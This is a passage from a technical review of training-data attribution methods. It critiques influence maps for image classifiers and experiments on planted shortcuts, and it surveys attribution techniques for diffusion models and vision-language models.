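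A separate problem is that the network never trained on the images in the pool, so they can't have contributed to its present predictions. They can only show what it would learn next. Wei and colleagues make a similar distinction between a finished model's sensitivity to an image, which an analyst can still measure, and the image's contribution during training, which can't be determined from the finished model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that examples with a large past influence on a model aren't necessarily the best choice for its further training.

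Pool images may also have different gradients from training images. Training lowers the loss on the images it uses, which shrinks their gradients and can change their direction. Repeating the test on the 45,000 images that the network trained on would be easy and would remove this difference, though the test would still measure the effect of only one more training step.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

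The intervals in the table treat the 1,000 pairs as independent, but the pairs come from only 50 test images. If a test image has a large gradient, a step on any of its 20 partners tends to change its loss a lot, so its 20 results are likely to resemble one another. The standard correction multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 19ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two results for the same test image. Bacha and George don't report ρ, so this new calculation tries three values:

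| ρ | Intervals become wider by a factor of | Levels where the interval still excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% to 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 20% to 40% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | None |

The result at 20% is the most robust and remains significant until ρ reaches about 0.42.

A few test images may also dominate the averages. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05, and no step can lower it by more than that. The average fall of 0.218 for complete images must therefore come largely from test images with higher losses. Resampling whole test images would account for this grouping. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) similarly resampled whole patients to get its intervals.

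### The fill, the label and the shape of the selection

About half of the difference at 20% comes from the control, since the random pixels raised the loss by 0.083 and the map's pixels lowered it by 0.078. The flat fill may raise the loss more when pixels are scattered than when they are clustered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that fixed fill values can confound such tests. Shifting each map to another part of the image would give a control with the same clustering.

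No selection helped as much as the complete image. The top 10% of pixels gave 72% of the complete image's benefit, but the top 30% gave only 19%, so adding the next 20% made the image less useful. If the map ranked pixels by their contribution and the fill were neutral, the benefit should keep growing until only harmful pixels were left to add.

Even random pixels lowered the loss at 10%, when the other 90% of the image was a flat colour. The label may explain this, because the top-ranked images usually belong to the test image's class, and a training step on a blank image labelled "horse" could make the network more likely to predict "horse" for any picture. The test doesn't include a row for 0%, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the label alone.

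A more important missing comparison is with an ordinary heatmap of the training image, computed without any test image. If this heatmap outlined the horse, its pixels would probably do better than random ones too. The insertion test therefore doesn't show that the map depends on the test image in a useful way.

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tests an even simpler baseline, which squares the pixel derivatives and averages them over the training set to get one fixed map for all images. On computer-generated scenes with known object positions, this map overlapped with the objects more than integrated gradients did (0.149 against 0.109). Yet insertion scores ranged only from 0.492 to 0.505 across all the methods, and a random map scored 0.503. This version of the test inserted pixels into the image being classified, but the result shows that insertion scores can miss clear differences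 in which regions maps highlight.

### A sheep classified as a dog

Bacha and George also used the maps to explain why a network classified a photograph of a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images, ranked lowest by Grad-Cos, were a photograph of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together. In the second photograph, the map marked the dog.

The map shows which of the two animals contributed to the error, which the whole-image score could not. But the answer is easy to guess from the label. A photograph labelled "dog" pushes the network towards "dog", and an ordinary heatmap for that label would probably mark the dog too. The resemblance between the dalmatian and the sheep is also weak evidence, since anyone who already knows that the dalmatian ranked first will look for similarities.

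Replacing the dog in the second photograph and retraining the model would test the explanation directly, but a fair test would edit many of the harmful images at once.

### A red patch that is missing from the test image

Bacha and George also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but left the test images unaltered. The network learned to use the square as a shortcut and often labelled test sheep "cow".

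They then compared two explanations for one of these errors. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method that uses the last convolutional layer, mainly highlighted the sheep in the test image and couldn't mark the red square, because the test image had none. The training images with the highest Grad-Cos scores showed sheep with the red square, and the influence map marked the square in them.

This is the best argument for looking at training images, but it isn't an even test of influence maps, because Grad-CAM received an image without the square and the influence map received one with it. An ordinary heatmap of a training sheep might have marked the square just as clearly. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse watermark that way. The comparison also didn't really test the ranking, because if every training sheep had the square, a randomly chosen one would have revealed it.

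The map is also hard to interpret. Bacha and George conclude that the square largely drives the network's predictions, but this test image has no square, so the square's effect on it must be indirect. The square let the network classify the training sheep without learning much about sheep, much as the points on the first axis accounted for part of the label in the altered ridge example. Painting over the square would probably make a training image more useful for recognising this test sheep. A heatmap that shows only the magnitude of the derivatives doesn't distinguish a feature that helps recognition from one that hinders it.

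### Varying the share of patched images

To measure the effect more systematically, Bacha and George trained the small network on three CIFAR-10 classes: dogs, ships and automobiles. They put a coloured patch in the lower right corner of some of the dog images and trained a new network for each of 17 proportions of patched dogs, from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the networks increasingly labelled ships with the patch as dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the patch fell only when nearly all the training dogs had the patch.

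For each proportion, they took five ships with the patch and computed maps for the ten most harmful training images per ship. They measured what share of the top 10% of pixels lay inside the patch. This share rose with the proportion of patched dogs, as we would expect if the maps find the shortcut.

There are several reasons for caution:

- The test ships contain the patch, unlike the test sheep in the previous experiment. An ordinary heatmap of the ship could therefore have found it.
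- Each proportion has only 50 maps, from five test images.
- The measure combines ranking with localisation. If 5% of the dogs have a patch, most of the harmful images may have none, and their maps have no patch to mark. The share could rise with the proportion even if the maps became no better at finding patches.
- The highest possible share depends on the size of the patch. For example, a 5 by 5 patch has 25 pixels, and the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image has about 102. Even a perfect map would score only 24%, while a random one would score about 2.4%.

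A heatmap might also highlight a conspicuous patch whether or not the network uses it. Comparison with the networks trained without patches can't rule this out, because their training images contain no patch to highlight. A better control would put the same number of patches on images from all three classes, so that the patch is just as visible but doesn't predict the label.

### False alarms on visible marks

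Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested ordinary heatmaps with a control of this kind. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. They counted a network as relying on the planted signal if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

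They then gave both kinds of network images with the tag, and compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 means that the two are identical. These are the results for SmoothGrad:

| Images | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly when the network did not use it. Influence maps use a different derivative, so they may behave differently, but the same problem could explain some of the highlighting on the coloured patches.

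Adebayo and colleagues also ranked training images with influence functions. When the network relied on the planted signal, more of the top-ranked images contained it, but only if the test image contained it too. They advise analysts to choose such a test image, but analysts can do this only if they already suspect the right feature. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about unknown signals. It compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may effectively reveal the difference.

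Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who saw the top-ranked training images gave both the normal and the defective classifier a median rating of 3, even when they knew that shortcuts were possible. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps did not clearly reject the defective classifier either. Only those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

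Bacha and George ran no user study. The closest evidence is the text experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which nine students found more planted words with the combined method than with either method alone. The students could also try their own inputs on the model. They did so 29 times on average with the combined method and 6 times with influence scores alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra inputs that the maps prompted them to try.

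### Checks with randomised networks

Any explanation of a trained network should change if the network forgets what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into two tests for ordinary heatmaps:

- **Random parameters:** Replace the network's parameters with random values, either one layer at a time or from the top layer downwards, and compare the heatmaps before and after.
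- **Random labels:** Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it memorises them, and compare its heatmaps with those of the original network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed when the parameters were randomised. Its heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses neither training data nor a network. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Randomising the top layers disrupted the signs of their scores, but the strongest pixels stayed in similar places, so the heatmaps still looked convincing. Taking absolute values, as Bacha and George do in their layer maps, can hide these sign changes.

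SmoothGrad may be less dependable than plain gradients. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the first test to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images. After the final classifier was randomised, the SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The SmoothGrad correlation was 0.81 when the last block of features was randomised as well, and fell to 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too.

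Bacha and George cite the 2018 study in support of gradient-based heatmaps, but they did not run these tests on their influence maps. The earlier result may not hold for these maps, because they are computed by differentiating the similarity of two gradients instead of a class score. The randomisation test by Hanawa and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, since it covered only the ranking of whole images.

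Influence maps also need the comparison proposed earlier between two test images of the same class, which ordinary heatmaps don't need. If the map is the same for every test image of a dog, it reflects the "dog" label rather than the individual test image.

Passing a randomisation check would not be enough to validate the maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes that the version that starts from the top layer has important shortcomings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a hypothesis test against a randomised network, but considers even this a low bar.

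### Locating shortcuts without training examples

Some methods find shortcuts using only heatmaps of test images. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced one called OSCAR, which starts from a suspected attribute such as a person's sex:

1. Take the network under investigation and train two more. One does the same task on data balanced for the attribute, and the other predicts the attribute itself.
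2. Compute heatmaps for the same test images with all three networks. Divide each heatmap into regions, rank the regions by their average score, and take each region's median rank over all the images.
3. Calculate how closely the first network's ranking matches the attribute network's ranking, after removing what both have in common with the balanced network.
4. Map how much each region contributes to this match.

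Step 3 uses a partial correlation. If r_TA, r_TB and r_AB are the correlations between the rankings of the tested (T), attribute (A) and balanced (B) networks, it is

(r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

If the tested and attribute networks have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the balanced network, their partial correlation is only 0.02. The balanced network then accounts for nearly all of the correlation between the other two.

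In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. In the biased training set, 99.5% of the blond people were women and 99.5% of the others were men. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97, and the maps highlighted features such as the lower part of the face. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training set, the partial correlation fell and eventually became negative, and the maps shifted towards the hair. The partial correlations were stable when the researchers retrained the networks with different random seeds.

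They then used the region maps to reduce the weight of the suspicious regions inside the network, without retraining it. As a control, they moved the values in each map to the wrong places. The table gives the accuracy for the group on which the network did worst, such as blond men:

| Network and images | Unchanged | With the region map | With misplaced maps, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
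| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large improvement on faces is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because changing the marked regions changed the network's behaviour and changing other regions did not have the same effect. The results on chest X-rays are much weaker. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because the relevant signs of disease appear in different places in different patients.

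OSCAR has better experimental support than influence maps for locating shortcuts, and it can detect cues that people can't see. But the analyst has to name the attribute in advance, have labels for it, and train two extra networks. The same region must also show roughly the same thing in every image. The red-square experiment would still be difficult, because OSCAR needs test images in which the attribute varies, and none of the sheep in that experiment's test images had a square. Influence maps have none of these requirements, and they identify particular training images. They would be most useful for finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but the people looking for the red square and the coloured patch already knew about them.

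### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing evidence is a retraining test in which the *training* images lose the marked regions. The erased handwritten digit in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* doesn't supply it, because that check altered only the test image. A suitable experiment could combine the controls from the studies above:

1. Plant a patch in half of the training images of one class. Make a second training set with the same number of patches spread evenly over all classes. The influence maps should mark the patch in the first set and largely ignore it in the second.
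2. Group the test images into, say, ten sets, some with the patch and some without. For each set, find the training images with the highest and lowest scores and compute their influence maps.
3. Remove an equally large region from each of these training images. Choose the region in five ways: with the influence map, with an ordinary heatmap of the training image, with an influence map for a different test image of the same class, with an influence map from a randomised network, and with a shifted copy of the influence map.
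4. Fill the gap with the same region from another training image. As a sixth condition, remove exactly the patch and restore the original pixels.
5. Retrain from scratch with 20 random seeds per condition, and compare the predictions on each set of test images.

The fill in step 4 avoids flat colours that the network would never otherwise see. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) similarly used content from other training images to weaken the link between labels and backgrounds. Restoring the original pixels is even cleaner, and it also shows the largest effect that a perfect map could achieve. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends this kind of replacement when a paired source image exists.

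With ten sets of test images, six conditions and 20 seeds, the experiment needs 1,200 training runs. At one minute per run for a small network, that is 20 hours. Twenty seeds should remove most of the noise, since Wei and colleagues found that 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit of 100.

The most informative comparison is between the influence map and the ordinary heatmap. If removing the regions marked by either map has the same effect, the analyst could skip the gradient similarity and look at heatmaps of the top-ranked training images. The central claim of training feature attribution would be supported if the influence map's regions matter more, and matter most for the test images used to compute them. A positive result is far from certain. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that when Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels marked by ordinary heatmaps and retrained, several methods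 did little better than random rankings.

A planted patch is also easier to find than most real shortcuts. The watermarks in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs would make a good second test, because their positions are easy to check and nobody put them there for an experiment. Analysts who don't know about the watermarks could try to find them, some using influence maps and others using only ordinary heatmaps of the same photographs.

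## Image generators: attributing patches and concepts

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. During training, a program mixes each training image x with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The number ᾱ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as the step number t rises, often to 1,000. A network takes the noisy image, sometimes with a text prompt, and predicts the noise at every pixel. Its loss is the squared error of this prediction. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this until the image is finished.

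A generator builds a whole picture from many noise predictions, so the analyst first has to choose which number to attribute, as with a segmenter. The analyst may also care about only part of the picture. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, the character's owner will want to find the training images that influenced the character, not the pencil style.

### Measuring the output instead of the loss

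Most attribution methods for diffusion models add fresh noise to the generated picture and measure how training images affect the network's loss on it. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, object that a change in the loss may not reflect a change in the model's output. Suppose the true noise at one pixel is 1.0 and the network predicts 0.8. If retraining without one photograph changes the prediction to 1.2, the squared error stays at 0.04 even though the prediction has moved by 0.4.

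They measure the change in the score function instead, which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. (The name has nothing to do with attribution scores.) At each noise level, it is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative constant. Let s be the score function of the full model and s₋ᵢ that of a model retrained without training image i. The influence of that image on a generated picture x̂ is

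τᵢ = average over noise levels and noise draws of ‖s(x̂_t) − s₋ᵢ(x̂_t)‖²

Their method, TID, estimates this from gradients instead of retraining:

τᵢ ≈ average of (gᵀ G⁻¹ gᵢ)²

Here g and gᵢ are the gradients of the network's summed output on the generated picture and the training image, with the same noise added to both. G is a K-FAC approximation of the curvature. The square removes the sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the training image supported the picture or worked against it. Summing the output over all pixels also hides which part of the picture changed, so TID doesn't identify regions in either the generated picture or the training image.

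Liu and colleagues did check it by retraining. They removed the top 2% of training images for each of a fixed set of generated pictures, retrained the model, and regenerated the pictures from the same initial noise. Removing random images hardly changes such pictures, so a large change suggests that the removed images mattered. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) uses a similar definition of influence, in which a model retrained without the influential images should fail to reproduce the picture.

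The table shows how well the size of the change separates each method's removals from random ones. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation. CLIP is a separate network that compares the content of images. D-TRAK and DAS use gradients of the generator, and MUCS fine-tunes the generator to forget each picture.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (artworks) | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
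| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

TID's result on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.757 with the denoising loss in place of the summed output, to 0.758 with different noise added to the two images, and to 0.783 with the original gradient lengths kept. The leverage correction, which made a fivefold difference in the ridge example, hardly affected the result. The test removed the images selected for all the pictures at once, so it checks the rankings only as a group.

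Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, keep the direction of the change as well as its size. They derive how the score function at a noisy image z responds when a group of images gets slightly more weight in the training data:

change in s(z) = (ν(z) / ρ(z)) · (s_ν(z) − s_ρ(z))

ρ(z) is the probability density of z under the existing model, and ν(z) is its density under a model of the added images alone. The formula moves z towards the added images, most strongly where z is much more probable under them. Following this change through the generation steps gives a predicted change for every pixel of the finished picture. This localises the effect in the generated image, while the training images stay whole. The predictions correlated with the actual changes after retraining and fine-tuning.

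### Comparing patches without using the model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, score training images without using the generator at all. They build on a theoretical result by Kamb and Ganguli from 2024. A network that minimised the training loss exactly, with no other limits, could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible prediction for a network that sees only a small patch around each pixel and treats all positions alike. For each pixel, it is a weighted average over all the patches in the training set. If p is the noisy patch from the generated image, the weight of training patch u is

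W(u) = exp(−‖p − √ᾱ·u‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)) / Σᵥ exp(−‖p − √ᾱ·v‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ))

The sum runs over every training patch v, so the weights add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues use these weights as attribution scores.

For example, take patches of two pixels. The generated patch is (1, 0), and the training patches are A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.5) and C = (0, 1). To keep the calculation simple, let the random noise happen to be zero, so that p is √ᾱ · (1, 0):

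| ᾱ | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (little noise) | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.64 | 0.552 | 0.354 | 0.093 |
| 0.10 (heavy noise) | 0.349 | 0.339 | 0.312 |

The closest patch gets nearly all the weight when there is little noise. Heavy noise makes the weights almost equal, so they contain little information, and the method therefore uses only the less noisy half of the steps. If A and C came from the same photograph, that photograph's score at ᾱ = 0.64 would be about 0.65.

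The full method scores a training image by summing the weights of its 100 best patches for each position in the generated image, adding these sums across positions, and averaging over five noise levels. Each term links one patch of the generated image to one patch of the training image, so the method identifies the relevant regions in both.

Zhao and colleagues tested the whole-image scores by retraining. These are the linear datamodeling scores for generated images:

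| Method | Uses the generator | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw pixels | No | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CLIP similarity | No | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Patch weights | No | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The patch weights did almost as well as D-TRAK, but even D-TRAK's correlations are low. Cosine similarity between gradients, which Bacha and George use to rank images for classifiers, did no better than comparing raw pixels. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of loss and mismatched noise may be partly responsible.

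In a second test, Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images that scored highest for a generated picture, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same seed. On the faces, the picture changed by a median pixel distance of 14.4 when images were scored with the patch weights, 13.2 with D-TRAK, and 10.3 with CLIP. When the change was measured by CLIP similarity, it was slightly larger with D-TRAK than with the patch weights. The evidence for the patches themselves is weaker. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which the highlighted training patches resemble parts of the generated image, but they never removed only those patches.

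Zhao and colleagues' method does attribution without a model. They call it a principled guess about any model trained on the same data. They argue that its scores hold up across architectures and training set-ups, and that much of the link between data and output therefore doesn't depend on the model. The method also works for proprietary generators whose parameters are secret, as long as the analyst has the training images.

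However, the method gives the same answer for every model trained on those images. It could not distinguish a model that relies on a watermark from one that ignores it, and it would necessarily fail Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) describes three generators with the same architecture, trained on the same scenes of one to three objects, that differed only in how the network received the objects' locations. One could place up to seven objects correctly, while the others could place up to two and three, a difference the training patches can't explain.

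Bradley also tested the assumption that networks work locally. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, the prediction at a pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels, but it usually depended on more than a few parts of the prompt. A word such as "watercolour" can affect the whole picture. Patch weights do not account for the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues tested them on small models without text prompts.

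### Drawing a box around the source of an object

People usually want to know about a whole object rather than a patch. *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to do this. The analyst marks an object in a generated picture, and the detector takes that picture, its prompt and one training image. It returns a box on the training image and a score. The method therefore works with regions in both images, but it finds only the one in the training image.

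To create examples with known answers, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on an object from a single photograph, then generated new pictures of it. That photograph is the correct source, and the photographs used for other objects are wrong, so if the object is a black cat, a photograph of any other cat is wrong. On a dataset with many kinds of object, the detector ranked the correct photograph first in 9.7% of cases and had a box accuracy of 72%. CountGD, the object-counting model they built it on, reached 4.9% and 43% without the extra training.

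This test works by retrieval. The detector doesn't use the generator's parameters, so it mainly learns to recognise the same object in two pictures. The generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, had trained on a huge image collection before the fine-tuning. Those earlier images presumably helped it draw a cat, but the test doesn't count them as sources.

One experiment did alter the training images. Nguyen and colleagues cropped photographs so that the object filled between 5% and 100% of the image, then fine-tuned the generator on each version. The attribution score rose steadily with the object's size. This would be useful evidence if they had measured the generated pictures independently, but they used the detector's own score.

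### Attributing one concept

A style has no box around it. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, narrow the question to a concept, which can be an object or a style. They keep the form of an influence function but change both losses:

influence of image i on concept c = ∇L_concept(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_train(i)

For the pencil drawing of Pikachu, the concept loss works as follows:

1. Take a noisy version of the drawing and predict its noise twice, once with the prompt "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and once with "pencil drawing".
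2. Subtract the second prediction from the first. The difference d is the part that depends on "Pikachu".
3. Add a multiple of d to the first prediction and hold the result fixed as a target. The loss is the squared distance between the network's prediction and this target.

A training step that lowers this loss makes the output more like Pikachu. The loss for a training image has the same form, but its target is set so that lowering the loss makes the output more like that image. A high influence therefore means that a step that makes the output more like the training image also makes it more like Pikachu.

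Local attribution takes the noisy images from the steps that produced one particular picture, while global attribution takes them from many new pictures of the concept. When the generated picture showed a dog resembling a bulldog, local attribution for "dog" returned training images of similar dogs. Both versions trace a concept in the generated pictures without marking a region, and they score each training image as a whole.

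Park and colleagues checked Concept-TRAK by retrieval, counting how many of the ten top-ranked training images contained the concept. In one test, the training set had blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and the model then had to generate red triangles:

| Method | Triangles in the top ten | Red shapes in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK (one ranking per concept) | 80% | 90% |
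| DAS | 100% | 0% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% |
| TRAK | 60% | 30% |

This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the last three methods each produce one ranking for the whole picture. No training image is both red and a triangle, so each method's two percentages can add up to at most 100%. DAS and D-TRAK reached that limit. A test on faces had a similar limit. Its training set contained no smiling men with glasses, so each face had at most two of the three attributes, and a single ranking could average at most 67%. DAS scored 67% and Concept-TRAK 97%.

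The results confirm that shape and colour need separate rankings. They don't show that the model learned "red" from the images that Concept-TRAK ranked highest, because an analyst could get 100% on both tests by sorting the training images by their labels, without looking at the model.

Concept-TRAK loses most of its advantage in global attribution. When Park and colleagues averaged the gradients for DAS and D-TRAK over 256 generated pictures of a concept, all three methods scored 100% on the faces. On another benchmark, in which a text-to-image model learns a new object or style from known images, Concept-TRAK scored 0.91, DAS 0.90 and D-TRAK 0.89.

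For single pictures on this benchmark, the changes that turn TRAK into Concept-TRAK raised the share of known images found from 0.04 to 0.955. The largest gain, from 0.564, came from scaling the gradients at every step to the same length. But Park and colleagues froze the generator and used the known images to learn only the numbers that represent a new word, so the test doesn't show whether the method can trace how training images changed the network's parameters.

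They give two reasons for not using the linear datamodeling score. Many concepts are so common that a model trained on half the images can still learn them, and training even a minimal text-to-image model takes about eight days on one graphics processor. The first reason doesn't apply when a concept is removed completely. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of a group, such as an artistic style, by retraining without the whole group, and approximates that retraining with unlearning.

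*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) learns how much weight to give the gradients of different parameters, and uses this to rank training images separately for subject, style and background. The learned weights also consistently raised the linear datamodeling scores of existing methods.

### Following a factor through the denoising steps

Concept-TRAK still reduces a training image's effect to one number, even though one image may matter in the early steps and another in the later ones. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores and compared the network's internal responses to them. The median distance between the responses within a pair was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for the same photograph with different noise. The responses therefore contain information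 that the score lacks, but this doesn't show that the information is about influence.

Their method, CADT, records how the response to one factor, such as colour, develops during denoising:

1. Run the network twice on the same noisy image, with conditions that differ only in that factor, such as "red triangle" and "blue triangle". Subtract the internal activations of the second run from those of the first. If two activations are (5, 2) for red and (5, −1) for blue, the difference is (0, 3), and the part that responds only to the triangle cancels out.
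2. Repeat this at several noise levels and in several layers. Record how strong the differences are and the direction in which they change between steps. Together, these records form the trajectory.
3. Compute a trajectory for every training image in the same way.
4. Score each training image by

   hᵀ (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ hᵢ

   where h and hᵢ are the trajectories of the generated and training images, and the rows of Z are the trajectories of all the training images. CADT does this for small blocks of the trajectory and adds up the results.

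The formula in step 4 has the same form as the coefficient αᵢ in the ridge example, with trajectories in place of inputs. CADT narrows both the generated image and the training image to a factor, but it doesn't mark a region on either.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with red triangles. On average, 92% of CADT's ten top-ranked images had the right shape and 94% had the right colour. For shape, DAS scored 37%, TRAK 34% and D-TRAK 1%. D-TRAK ranked images almost entirely by colour here, but entirely by shape in Park and colleagues' version of the test. Which factor dominates a whole-image ranking apparently depends on details of the model or the test.

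The comparisons on real images do not include Concept-TRAK, CADT's closest competitor. For generated cats and dogs in five painting styles, 89% of CADT's ten top-ranked training images had the right style, but only 15% had the right object. For each of the other methods, at most 3% had the right object. Stable Diffusion had learned about cats and dogs before it was fine-tuned on the paintings, so many of the relevant training images were probably not in the set searched.

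A test with wrong labels comes closer to measuring influence. Zhang and colleagues relabelled some animal photographs as plants, trained a generator on them, and looked for these photographs among the sources each method identified for generated "plants". CADT scored 38% for the top ten and D-TRAK 34%. Replacing the more elaborate formula in step 4 with a plain cosine between trajectories raised CADT's score to 51%.

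Most of these tests use retrieval, but Zhang and colleagues also retrained models on two styles of painting. Removing all the paintings in one style raised the denoising error for that style more than for the other, relative to removing the same number at random. This experiment didn't use CADT's scores, but in another they removed CADT's top-ranked images, and the retrained models differed more from the original than models retrained after random removal did. That gives the ranking some support, but they did not compare it with removals chosen by other attribution methods or measure whether the models lost the particular factor.

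## Vision-language models: influence through sparse features and image patches

A vision-language model takes in images and text together and writes text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design with three parts:

1. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a list of features for each one.
2. A small network called a merger combines every 2 by 2 block of patches into one image token, which has the same length as the embedding of a word.
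3. A language model reads the image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence. In an earlier Qwen model, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image tokens enter the language model just as word embeddings do.

According to *ResVision* (2026), a later Qwen model uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each image token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a photograph of 512 by 384 pixels becomes 192 tokens. Google's Gemma 4 models mostly follow a similar plan, with 16-by-16 patches, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists upper limits of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image.

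A vision-language model predicts only text, so its training loss has one term for each text token it predicts and none for image tokens. The additive token split therefore assigns all of a training example's influence to the words of the answer and none to the image. Finding the relevant patches requires dividing the influence among the network's activations at the patches' positions.

### Sparse features in language models

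Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) worked out such a division for language models in *Correcting Influence*. They object that the token split treats tokens as independent, although neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so a token's share also reflects the tokens around it.

They divide the influence among the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

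r = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c), x̃ = W₂r + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so r lists how active each feature is. The second formula rebuilds the activation from the active features. Yu and colleagues insert the autoencoder in the middle of the network and pass x̃ to the upper layers in place of x. The output then depends on the features and can be differentiated through them.

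(*Concept Influence* also combines sparse features with influence functions, but there the feature is the output to explain, and the training examples stay whole.)

Let g(r) be the gradient of a training example's loss with respect to the upper layers' parameters, g_test the same gradient for the test example, and C the curvature. The score of feature j is

Aⱼ = −rⱼ · ∂P/∂rⱼ, where P(r) = g_testᵀ C⁻¹ g(r)

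The minus sign turns P into the effect on the test loss, so a negative score means the feature helps the training example lower that loss. Yu and colleagues describe positive scores as helpful, which doesn't match the sign in their formula. The same double backpropagation that produces an influence map gives the scores of all the features in one backward pass from P. On a language model with 1 billion parameters, this reduced the time for one pair of examples from about 40 seconds to 2.2 seconds.

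### Why the score includes the activation

A derivative measures only sensitivity, so it can be large for a feature that isn't active in the training example. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive in any given example, and multiplying the derivative by the activation sets their scores to zero.

The one-weight model from the section on influence maps shows the difference. Let its input be a feature with activation r, its weight 0.5 and its label 3, so that the training gradient is (0.5r − 3)r. If C⁻¹g_test is −1, then P is 3r − 0.5r², and the feature's exact contribution is P(r) − P(0):

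| Activation r | Exact contribution to P | Derivative alone | Activation × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

The product is right for the inactive feature and close for a weakly active one. It has the wrong sign for a strongly active feature, as gradient × input did in the ridge example.

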